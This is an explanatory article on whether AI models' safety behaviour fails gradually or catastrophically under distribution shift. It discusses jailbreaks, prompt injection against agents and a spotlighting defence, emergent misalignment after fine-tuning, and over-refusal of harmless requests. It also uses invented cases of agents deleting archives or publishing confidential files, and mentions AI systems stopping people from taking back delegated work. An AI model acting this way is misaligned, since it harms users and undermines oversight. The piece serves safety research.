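# Graceful and catastrophic failure of safety behaviour under distribution shift in aligned AI models

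## Safety training, distribution shift and graceful failure in engineering

Large language models are programs that write text, and increasingly operate other software, using patterns learned from very large collections of examples. The companies that build them also train them in safety behaviour: refusing harmful requests, staying within the scope their users have authorised and not deceiving anyone. This training covers a finite set of situations, and people use the models in many others. Researchers call the difference between training and use "distribution shift", and they call situations the training did not cover "out of distribution".

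Safety behaviour often survives out of distribution, but not always. Its loss is graceful, roughly speaking, if it is gradual, does little harm at each step, is noticeable, and can be undone. The loss is catastrophic if severe harm follows a small change with no usable warning. Engineers drew this distinction for machines long before anyone needed it for language models.

### How a model comes to refuse

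A language model is a neural network, which consists of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are the model's weights, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes this training in stages. In pre-training, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge, but given a question about making poison, it continues the text in whatever way such texts tend to continue. Developers then change the model's behaviour in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they like and penalise the ones they don't, often based on human ratings. They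 alternate between this training and tests until the results meet their specification.

Most safety training happens in post-training. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods: the two just described, constitutional AI (in which a written set of principles guides the feedback) and methods that optimise directly on people's preferences between answers. According to the review of earlier work in *ALTSTEER* (2026), developers have mostly used these methods to teach models to refuse harmful requests.

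A language model's refusals sound much alike whatever the request, while nearly all its other responses vary with the request. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) measured this similarity with self-BLEU, a score that rises as the texts in a set repeat one another's wording, and found the score significantly higher for responses to harmful instructions than for responses to normal ones. Both sets of instructions came from the same distribution, so the difference is due to the refusals rather than the prompts. The paper interprets this as a sign that a model learns refusal as a special case, in a sparsely populated region of its possible outputs, and that such behaviour may be easy to learn and just as easy to overwrite. In the same experiments, safety responses written for the particular prompt did not collapse into one fixed output, so refusals need not be this uniform.

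*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes that safety-trained models tend to associate words such as "kill" with refusal, so a model may refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a frozen process. This is called over-refusal, and in most models it has grown worse as protection against harmful content has improved. It suggests that the model has learned a rule based on surface wording. When the wording changes, such a rule will fail in both directions, refusing harmless requests that contain alarming words and allowing harmful ones that are phrased politely.

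Some developers have moved away from outright refusals. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that judges the output instead of the request and penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity. The model can then give a partial or redirected answer instead of having to choose between full help and none. The designers aimed to make failures less severe as well as less frequent. The failures that remained were less severe both in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides this method.

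### Counting failures

The standard measure of refusal is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. The name comes from tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past safety training. A large test produces too many responses for people to read, so researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, decide which ones are harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four published judges, all from 2024, with human readers and found that the judges did little better than chance on average. Earlier studies had reported high agreement between judges and people. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from a standard collection and put them to four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), both directly and with several kinds of jailbreak. They collected 6,642 human labels on a five-level scale, where level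 1 is an explicit refusal, level 2 an indirect refusal, level 3 partial compliance with caveats, and level 5 full compliance. Responses at level 3 or above counted as harmful.

Distribution shift also explains the judges' errors. Developers had validated the judges on tidier material, but jailbreaks distort a model's prose, each model has its own style, and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others, such as explicit violence. One jailbreak method, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes to the spelling, so a judge will eventually flag a harmless response as harmful. The researchers correct for these errors by multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, which is the fraction of flagged responses that are harmful. If the measured rate is 60% and half of the flagged responses are harmful, the corrected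 rate is 30%.

The "near chance" result needs careful interpretation, however, because the human readers saw only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged. This sample leaves out most plain refusals, which any judge gets right. It also leaves out harmful responses the first judge missed, so the correction can lower an attack success rate but never raise it. The paper's class counts are also inconsistent, with 1,437 responses listed as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but 78% given as the harmful share. Finally, the readers scored willingness to comply, not whether the instructions would work, so even a perfect judge's scores on this scale would reveal little about how much damage a response could do.

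### Three ways to leave the training set

*Understanding and controlling LLM generalization*, one researcher's agenda, states that developers will never be able to train a model on all the contexts it will meet in use. Many policies fit the same training data about equally well, and the data alone don't determine which one the model learns. These policies behave differently only on inputs the training data don't cover. So a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting, as the UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda.

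The setting can differ because the inputs have changed. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, the Berkeley researcher Benjamin Plaut cites a 2018 case in which neural networks that had learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the original hospital, though the disease and the task were the same. Jailbreaks also change the inputs, but in their case an adversary searches for inputs on which the model does badly.

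Safety behaviour can also fail because the model's weights have changed. Suppose a company fine-tunes a finished model on radiology reports, and the model then answers a harmful request identical to one it refused before. "Distribution shift" strictly refers to data, so using it for this case stretches the term. But the practical problem is the same, because the original developer tested the safety behaviour before the weights changed.

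Tasks can change as well. An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a command line, with software (the "scaffolding") that lets it plan and act over many steps. The model may have had most of its safety training as a chatbot. If a user asks it to tidy a company's file storage, it may have to decide, forty steps in, whether to delete a folder that looks unused. Nobody has made a harmful request, so the habit of refusing such requests, which it learned in safety training, doesn't obviously help it decide.

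Real cases combine these kinds of shift. An agent working on a long task also reads inputs unlike anything in its training, and its owner may have fine-tuned it beforehand.

"In distribution" and "out of distribution" are coarse categories. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former researcher in a lab that modelled brain function with neural networks, compares the training data to an island. If a network has learned to recognise certain forks from certain angles, a new fork of similar design, seen from familiar angles, is technically out of distribution but close to shore. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table and against the light, is far out to sea. If the training set had forks with three tines and with five, a four-tined fork is in a lake, with training data on most sides. If the set ran from three tines to five, a six-tined fork is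 in a bay, because its material, shape and lighting are familiar but its number of tines is outside the range the network has seen.

The essay reports no experiment, and forks are a loose analogy for ethical decisions, but its practical point is sound. The claim that a model "fails out of distribution" is not very informative unless it specifies the direction and distance of the shift. Shift size is the distance from training along one named axis, such as context length or distance moved in weight space. It makes sense to ask whether safety declined slowly or suddenly only when the shift size is known. According to the essay, most evaluations stay close to the training distribution, which would help to explain what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap", the finding that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use.

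### Lifts, sea walls and reactors

Each steel rope that holds up a lift consists of many thin wires, which break one at a time with age. The rope weakens gradually, so inspectors can count the broken wires and replace it long before it would part. Engineers call this graceful degradation. A chain with one flawed link, by contrast, carries its full load until the link snaps. The lift also has more ropes than it needs to hold it, which is redundancy. Springs clamp its brake shut and electric power holds the brake open, so the car stops if the power fails. This is fail-safe design, in which a system defaults to a harmless state when a part fails. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that refusal in language models tends to default to an unsafe state instead.

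A rope degrades gracefully only if somebody inspects it. Without inspection, even gradual wear can come as a surprise. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety and security glossary defines a latent weakness as an undetected degradation in part of a safety layer, which may then fail to perform when it is needed in an emergency.

The same glossary defines the opposite of graceful degradation, a cliff edge effect, as an instance of severely abnormal conditions caused by "an abrupt transition from one status of ..." after a small deviation in a parameter or a small variation in an input. For example, emergency generators behind a sea wall stay dry when floodwater is ten centimetres below the top of the wall. If the water rises to ten centimetres above the top, the generators may be submerged, and the plant may lose the power it needs to cool its reactor. The definition requires both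 an abrupt change and a severe result, but one can occur without the other. A reading light that cuts out at a low battery voltage, for instance, fails abruptly without harming anyone.

Nuclear engineers deal with cliff edges mainly by keeping away from them. SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists, among the lessons of the Fukushima Daiichi accident, independent layers of defence and design margins wide enough to avoid cliff edge effects. Engineers can set such a margin only if they know roughly where the edge is, as they do for a sea wall of known height. Nobody has equivalent knowledge for a language model.

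### Plaut's case for caution

When a system's limits are unknown, one response, proposed by Plaut, is to have it notice when its situation becomes unfamiliar and act more cautiously. He reasons that a developer presumably wouldn't release a system that misbehaved in training, so if it misbehaves in use, a difference between training and use is the likely cause. He grants exceptions, such as faults that were present all along but too rare for anyone to find, and harm that arises between several agents that each behave safely alone.

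Plaut then considers the alternatives. Training on every possible situation fails because new kinds of situation keep arising after training. Training a system always to generalise correctly fails because the training data may not contain the answer, and the system cannot infer it from them however capable it is. He gives the example of a coffee-making robot that has only worked on an uncluttered counter and then finds a vase in its way. Breaking the vase might be bad, good or neutral, and all three are compatible with the robot's training. Constant human supervision would catch the mistake, but people are too few and too slow, and an AI supervisor can misgeneralise as well. Plaut concludes that, since distribution shift is inevitable, systems should detect it and act cautiously, by asking for help or falling back on something known to be safe.

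Detecting unfamiliar inputs has proved the harder half of the problem. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a program is trained to collect a coin that always sits at the right-hand end of the level. By the end of training it gets the coin about 95% of the time, but if the coin is moved, the program skilfully jumps past it to the right-hand wall. Plaut and his collaborators let such a program hand over to a more competent player when it seemed unsure. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random at the start of each level. One of the two best methods had a fixed chance of asking at every time step, so the program was more likely to have received help the longer a level lasted. That works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm, but it would not help where pursuing the wrong goal did immediate damage.

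Getting models to act cautiously worked better. The group tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks with tools, using a prompt that told them to quit whenever they could not rule out negative consequences or lacked the information to proceed safely. Average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. Only mentioning that quitting was allowed raised safety by 0.17. Plaut concedes that the experiment used a single benchmark and did not test a general reminder to be careful, which might have worked as well. The scores were also assigned by a language model.

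One objection is that a system with bad goals would not ask for help. Plaut accepts this, but he intends the method to be used in training, to produce systems that are uncertain about their objective and so have a reason to ask. He does not intend it to catch systems that have already gone wrong.

The mathematics behind the agenda brings the cliff edge back. In a model by Liaw and Plaut, a system that cannot ask for help must choose at each step between acting and abstaining. Abstaining is worth 0. Acting is worth $r(x)$, where $x$ is the situation and $|x|$ its distance from the training distribution. In familiar territory acting is worthwhile, so $r(0) > 0$. Far away it may be arbitrarily bad. The key assumption is Lipschitz continuity, which says that value cannot change faster than some fixed rate $L$:

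$$|r(x) - r(y)| \le L\,|x - y|.$$

It follows that $r(x) \ge r(0) - L|x|$, so acting is worthwhile at any distance below $r(0)/L$. Because losses can only grow gradually with distance, the system can explore outwards from what it knows, learn where acting goes badly and abstain further out. Liaw and Plaut prove that if situations also arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the system's average shortfall against the best possible policy shrinks towards zero.

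The safe radius shrinks as $r$ becomes steeper. With $r(0) = 1$, the radius is 10 when $L = 0.1$ and 0.01 when $L = 100$. At a true jump, no finite $L$ exists and the guarantee no longer holds. Plaut gives an example from radiology, in which a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray look similar but would differ in an important way if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm. He answers that a better measure of similarity would place them far apart. That may be right, but it helps only if the system's measure of unfamiliarity already tracks the danger, and in CoinRun the standard detectors missed a coin that had moved across the screen. Plaut also says that such smoothness assumptions work poorly for pairs of situations that are similar except that one is irreparable.

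Whether caution can work depends partly on whether a model's safety behaviour fails gradually or suddenly at the edge of its training distribution. How could anyone tell which way a model will fail?

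## Four properties that separate graceful from catastrophic failure

To find out how a model fails, testers can choose one axis of shift, such as conversation length, and record the failure rate at several points along it. The failure rate is the share of trials in which the safety behaviour is absent. Plotting it against shift size gives the model's failure curve. The failure is abrupt if the curve climbs from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of shift.

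Whether a loss of safety is catastrophic also depends on how much harm a single failure does (severity), whether anyone gets a usable sign of trouble before severe harm happens (warning), and whether anyone can restore the earlier state afterwards (recoverability). These properties often go together, but each can vary while the others stay the same.

### Steepness

A convenient model of a failure curve is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

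$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(s-m)}}$$

Here $s$ is the shift size and $p(s)$ the failure rate. The midpoint $m$ is the shift size at which the model fails half the time, and $k$ is the steepness. The transition width is the range of shift sizes over which the failure rate rises from 10% to 90%. The rate is 90% where $k(s-m) = \ln 9$ and 10% where $k(s-m) = -\ln 9$, so the width is $2\ln 9/k$, or about $4.39/k$.

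In an invented example, Model A has $k = 1$ and $m = 6$, which gives a width of 4.39. Model B has $k = 6$ and $m = 3.5$, which gives a width of 0.73.

| Shift size | Failure rate of A | Failure rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 12% | 95% |
| 6 | 50% | over 99.9% |

A single test at $s = 3$ cannot distinguish A from B, even though at $s = 4$ B fails almost every time and A still behaves safely in seven cases out of eight. A test at $s = 2$ is misleading, because B fails there only about once in 8,000 trials and a tester would probably prefer it. Only tests at several shift sizes, with enough trials at each, can show how steeply the failure rate rises with shift size.

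Real failure curves may not be logistic. A model's failure rate may level off at 60%, in which case the transition width as defined here doesn't exist. The rate may instead fall again at larger shifts. How researchers score responses can also make a curve look steeper or flatter than it is.

### Abrupt on which axis?

The transition width depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Suppose two models lose their safety behaviour as their input grows longer, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Model C's failure rate climbs from 10% to 90% between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, and model D's between 100,000 and 120,000. On a linear scale, C's transition is 4,000 tokens wide and D's is 20,000, so C fails more abruptly. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase covers a distance of 1, the same transitions are 0.70 and 0.08 wide, so D fails more abruptly.

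Anyone who claims that a model fails abruptly therefore has to name the scale as well as the axis. The right scale depends on how the shift grows in use. If each message adds a few hundred tokens to a conversation, the plain token count shows roughly how many messages pass between the first failures and near-total failure. If a developer doubles the maximum length with each release, the logarithm is more useful because it shows that C's transition spans more than two releases, while D's fits within one. A jump in the failure rate from 5% to 95% at a single point, however, remains a jump on every continuous scale.

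Shifts of the same size can also affect safety differently depending on their direction. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had a negligible effect. An axis that measures only the share of weights changed puts both experiments at the same point, so it also has to specify which weights change.

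### Severity and expected harm

Expected harm per trial is the failure rate multiplied by the mean severity of the failures. A model that fails in 12% of trials at severity 1 has an expected harm of 0.12, while one that fails in 1% of trials at severity 1,000 has an expected harm of 10, more than 80 times as much.

Failure can therefore be catastrophic even when the curve is gradual. Model A fails 1% of the time at a shift size of only 1.4, where its curve still looks almost flat. If each failure had severity 1,000, the expected harm at that point would already be 10.

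Researchers measure severity much less often than failure rates. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examined 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, 21 reported a harm score, and 23 did not define what counted as harmful.

OpenAI measured severity in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. A language model sorted unsafe answers into four levels, from negligible to high, according to how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers fell into the two upper levels, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. In the paper's controlled experiment, the model trained on safe completions failed slightly more often on openly malicious requests than the one trained on refusals, but the researchers judged that the additional failures were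 probably less severe.

The reverse can also happen. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the actions of AI agents that handled email, calendars and files while reading documents containing an attacker's hidden instructions. Its seven-level scale is based on whether an action is reversible, whether it reaches other people and whether it grants anyone new access. A defence called spotlighting, which marks retrieved text so that the model can tell it apart from its user's instructions, cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%. But episodes in the top two levels (new access rights, or a chain of escalating harmful actions) rose from one to three, out of 50 in each condition. That increase could easily be chance, and it would take many more runs to show that spotlighting makes the worst outcomes more common. Still, the lower attack success rate isn't evidence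 enough that it makes them rarer.

Both of these scales rank failures by severity but don't measure how much worse one level is than the next. A level-6 failure may be ten times as bad as a level-1 failure, or a thousand times. To calculate expected harm, someone has to assign a number to each level, and the result can depend more on those numbers than on the failure rate.

### Warning

A warning is a sign of trouble that reaches someone who can act on it, early enough to prevent the severe harm. The amount of warning depends on how quickly conditions move along the failure curve. If the shift grows by 0.1 a week as users find new uses for a model, model B takes about seven weeks to go from a 10% failure rate to 90%, and a weekly test at current conditions would catch the rise. But if a user pastes a very long document into a conversation and the shift jumps from 2 to 6, even model A's failure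 rate rises from 1.8% to 50% between one message and the next.

Warning signs can also appear inside the model while its behaviour still looks normal. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad ones. In their behavioural test, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But one component of the model's internal activity, which is typically strong in text by morally dubious characters, had already increased when 5% of the examples were bad and the behavioural test still showed 0% misalignment.

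This is a warning only for people who know which component to watch. The researchers identified it by comparing healthy models with already misaligned ones, so a new kind of failure might not show up in it.

### Recoverability

After a failure, people may need to restore the model, undo its effects on the world, or both. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that an operator can always roll back an agent's context (the text it is working from) by cutting off the later part. The operator can only partly undo the agent's actions in the outside world. If fine-tuning has damaged the weights, the developer can reload an earlier copy, provided one exists and someone knows it was sound.

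Further training may also repair a model. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. But on a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps.

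A later experiment complicates this result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested for hysteresis, where undoing the change that caused a failure does not restore the earlier behaviour. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Just 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round did misalign the model again. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that rapid realignment itself largely disappears under this control. The study used only one base model and eight test questions, so it doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but it does give a reason to check that a repair lasts and doesn't depend on something as superficial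 as answer length.

Restoring the world is harder. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for an exact restoration: there must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible for recovery must have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state.

The condition about outsiders applies to chatbots as well as agents. If a chatbot gives working instructions for a weapon to someone who wants them, nobody can make that person forget them. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a chatbot's mistakes as typically visible and recoverable, because the user can notice an error and ignore the answer, while an agent may change something permanently. That is fair for a false statement made to an honest user, but not for the weapon instructions.

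Restoring a saved copy can do new damage. In experiments with files and databases, Waghmare and Sufi found that it also erased what other people had added since the agent's change. They also rated 536 tools that agents use. They judged that 333 only read information and put 115 of the remaining 203 in their least reversible class. These ratings are drafts. One of the two authors reviewed a sample, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI, and his 148 ratings matched the drafts about half the time. Nearly all of his other ratings were stricter than the drafts.

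Someone, or the agent itself, also has to attempt recovery. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, pushing them off course in the middle of a task. They counted a recovery as successful if replaying the remaining steps of the original task from the recovered state still led to the right result. A screenshot would not have been enough, since a hidden settings file may have changed while the screen looks the same. Agents that carried on with the task rarely returned to the earlier state. When the researchers gave them that state as an explicit target, the success rate rose more than tenfold, though recovery remained incomplete. The errors had nothing to do with safety training, but an agent that doesn't undo its ordinary mistakes unprompted probably won't undo its unsafe actions either.

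### Mixed cases

If each property is either good or bad, one of the 16 combinations is fully graceful, one is fully catastrophic, and 14 are mixed. In each invented case below, one property differs from the other three.

| Case | Curve | Harm per failure | Warning | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After its twentieth message, a chatbot suddenly starts writing insults on request. Its tone had been slipping for a while, and a new conversation restores it. | Steep | Mild | Yes | Yes |
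| The longer its task, the more often an agent halts a factory's production line. Engineers see the trend in trial runs and can restart the line. | Gradual | Severe | Yes | Yes |
| Each week a sales bot gives slightly more unauthorised discounts, in a language nobody on its team reads. The firm can still cancel the orders. | Gradual | Mild | No | Yes |
| An agent copies outsiders into more and more trivial internal emails. A log flags the trend, but the outsiders have read the emails. | Gradual | Mild | Yes | No |
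| The longer its task, the more often an agent deletes the only copy of a patient archive, and nobody checks. | Gradual | Severe | No | No |
| After a small update, a chatbot starts telling strangers the first names of customers. Nobody notices for a month. | Steep | Mild | No | No |
| After a move to a new server, an agent starts publishing confidential files. An alarm had gone off the day before, and the staff ignored it. | Steep | Severe | Yes | No |
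| An agent suddenly wipes a company's database. A backup from an hour earlier restores it. | Steep | Severe | No | Yes |

The other six combinations have two good properties and two bad ones. For example, a chatbot may start swearing suddenly and without warning, but do little harm and stop when the user opens a new conversation.

The agents in the factory and the hospital could have identical failure curves. Testers who measured only how often each agent failed at each task length couldn't tell that the factory failure loses a day's production while the hospital failure permanently destroys records.

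### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low Stakes Alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes situation, a few decisions can do serious damage before anyone has time to retrain it.

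He argues that distribution shift is tolerable in low-stakes situations. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts as its developers keep retraining it on the new inputs. Since each mistake does little harm, the total harm during adaptation is also small.

He also states this as a formal goal. Let $\rho$ be the most that a single decision can matter, $d$ the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The system's total shortfall compared with an aligned one should then be at most of the order of

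$$\rho\, d\, \sqrt{T}.$$

The average shortfall per decision is therefore at most $\rho d/\sqrt{T}$, ignoring a constant factor, and this bound shrinks as the system stays in use. With $\rho = 1$ and $d = 100$, it is 1 after 10,000 decisions and 0.1 after a million. With $\rho = 1{,}000$, it is still 100 after a million decisions. The standard proof requires convexity, a mathematical property that neural networks lack, so Christiano relies on a looser argument that their training should behave similarly.

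This formula does not include steepness, so even if model B's failure rate jumps to 95%, the damage before retraining takes effect is still at most $\rho d$. Severity and recoverability both affect $\rho$, because Christiano values each decision by how well things would go if the system behaved perfectly from then on. A mistake that later good behaviour can repair therefore counts for little, while deleting an archive's only copy counts in full.

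When the stakes are high, even a low failure rate on a gradual curve may be unacceptable. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 500 independent decisions is 99%. In an earlier essay, *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016), Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He scores a system on its probability of catastrophe and, separately, on the reward it earns if no catastrophe occurs. A single score for expected harm could hide a higher risk of catastrophe if the system also reduced minor harms by enough to offset it.

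Developers in this position can't wait for a failure and learn from it. In principle, they could run the system in every possible environment before release, penalise each catastrophe and repeat until none remained. There are far too many environments for that, so the essay proposes training an adversary to search for the ones where the system fails. Christiano doubts this would be enough on its own.

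He also warns that a low-stakes world can be dangerous. Even when safeguards force every big change to happen in small steps over thousands of days, things can get steadily worse without any single shocking decision if people cannot understand what AI systems are doing at each step. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he described people delegating their work to a vast number of AI "employees". If that goes badly, people may have no one else to delegate to, and the AI systems may be powerful enough to stop them from taking the work back.

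## How scoring and averaging can create or hide an abrupt failure

Testers build a failure curve by scoring each response as safe or unsafe and averaging the scores at each shift size. Scoring can make a gradual change in the model look like a jump, and averaging can smooth many separate jumps into a gentle slope. AI researchers first debated these effects when discussing models' abilities rather than their safety.

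### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists tasks on which small models failed but performance rose sharply once models reached a certain size. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then jumped at 13 billion parameters (weights). The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion. These results suggest that dangerous abilities might also appear suddenly.

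In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed that the scoring had produced the jumps. The usual score for arithmetic was accuracy, which is 1 if every digit of the answer is right and 0 otherwise. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $L$ digits right with probability $p^L$. On five-digit answers, accuracy is 3% at $p = 0.5$, 17% at $p = 0.7$ and 59% at $p = 0.9$, so a steady improvement in $p$ looks like a late jump in accuracy.

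"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method could create an abrupt jump in performance. GPT-3 models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones, and the same outputs were then rescored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to get the right answer. The jump disappeared, and performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models sometimes got the whole answer right, at a rate above chance, which a small test misses. In safety testing, 100 trials of a model with a 1% failure rate will produce no failures 37% of the time, so the early part of a gradual curve can look like a flat zero.

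For LaMDA, the original score was 1 if the model gave the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced it with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and again the jumps disappeared. In BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also created a jump deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild images, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

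However, they had only four sizes of GPT-3, and with so few points a real jump between two sizes could look like a gradual change. They also said that some emergent abilities might be real.

Later papers have reported jumps that remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted models' performance during training against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve once the loss fell below a certain value. This result doesn't directly contradict the GPT-3 one, because it plots performance against loss rather than model size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks that occur together in several continuous measures. *Random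 Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained networks to add, varying only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. The networks still fell into separate clusters when measured by their largest loss on any single token, which is a continuous measure, so thresholds alone had not caused the split.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also criticises the emergence score used in the BIG-Bench analysis, which divides the full range of results by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes (the square root of the median squared step). If four successively larger models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, and the emergence score is $85/10 = 8.5$. That is too low to count as emergence, despite the 70-point jump between the last two models.

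Scoring explains some jumps but not all. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a claimed jump is more credible if it still appears after changes to the metric, the prompt and the slice of data tested.

### One bad step in fifty

The same arithmetic as in five-digit sums has a larger effect on AI agents, because they may take dozens of steps to finish a task. If each of 50 steps is safe with probability $q$, independently of the others, the whole run is safe with probability $q^{50}$.

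| Chance that each step is safe | Chance that all 50 steps are safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 95% | 8% |

The failure rate per step rises by less than five percentage points from the top row to the bottom, while the failure rate per run rises from 5% to 92%.

How steeply the failure rate of whole runs rises with the shift depends on how the failure rate per step grows. If the rate per step grows by one percentage point per unit of shift, single steps take 80 units to go from a 10% failure rate to 90%. Whole runs take only 4.3 units, over which the rate per step rises from 0.2% to 4.5%. If single steps instead follow the logistic curve of model A, with a midpoint of 6 and a transition width of 4.4, whole runs have a midpoint of 1.7 and a width of 3.1. In that case compounding mostly makes runs fail at smaller shifts, without making the failure much more abrupt.

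The steps in a real run are not independent. If 1% of runs go wrong at every step and the rest never do, then 99% of steps are safe and so are 99% of runs, rather than the 61% in the table. Multiplying per-step safety rates can therefore greatly overstate the danger when failures cluster in a few runs, so testers should also measure the safety of whole runs.

A researcher who wants to know what the model is disposed to do can fairly call the jump an artefact, because the model has changed only slightly and the jump would have appeared at a different point if each run had ten steps. The rate per step is more useful for forecasting, because it changes noticeably before most runs start to fail.

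If an agent deletes the only copy of an archive, the archive is lost even if the other 49 steps were safe. When a single bad step does the harm, the failure rate per run matters most, and a jump in that rate means a jump in real damage. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the choice of metric for an ability also depends on what the score means for mastery of the task. An answer of 7,000 to a sum that comes to 8,000 has only one wrong digit, but an accountant can't use it. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

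The rate of bad steps is a good measure of the total harm an agent does if each bad step does a little damage, such as a rude sentence in an email, because the harm then grows with the number of bad steps. It is a poor measure when a single bad step is enough to ruin the outcome.

### Cut-offs and decoding

Many safety tests start with a graded score and then reduce it to two categories. In their experiments on emergent misalignment, Rao and colleagues had a language model rate each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Following earlier work, they counted a response as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was above 50. They also point out that alignment, unlike arithmetic, has no smooth, calibrated measure to use instead.

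A cut-off at 30 can make a steady decline look sudden. Suppose the alignment scores at each shift size are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of scores below 30 then rises from 10% to 90% while the mean falls by about $2.56\sigma$, which is about five points if the scores vary little ($\sigma = 2$) and 51 points if they vary widely ($\sigma = 20$). Two models whose average scores decline at the same rate can therefore have very different failure curves.

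Testers can move the cut-off to check whether it created the jump. If the average falls gradually past 30, a cut-off of 40 will put the jump at a smaller shift and a cut-off of 20 will put it at a larger one. If the scores drop from 80 to 10 at a single shift size, cut-offs of 20, 30 and 40 will all put the jump there.

The coherence rule keeps nonsensical answers out of the misaligned count. If a model starts to produce nonsense at large shifts, its curve may come back down even though the model has not recovered.

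Decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text, can also make a failure curve steeper. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and deterministic ("greedy") decoding always picks the most probable one. If the probability of opening with a refusal falls from 51% to 49%, greedy decoding switches from always refusing to always complying, even though the model's probabilities have hardly changed. Each prompt's failure rate is then either 0% or 100%, so its curve can only move in jumps.

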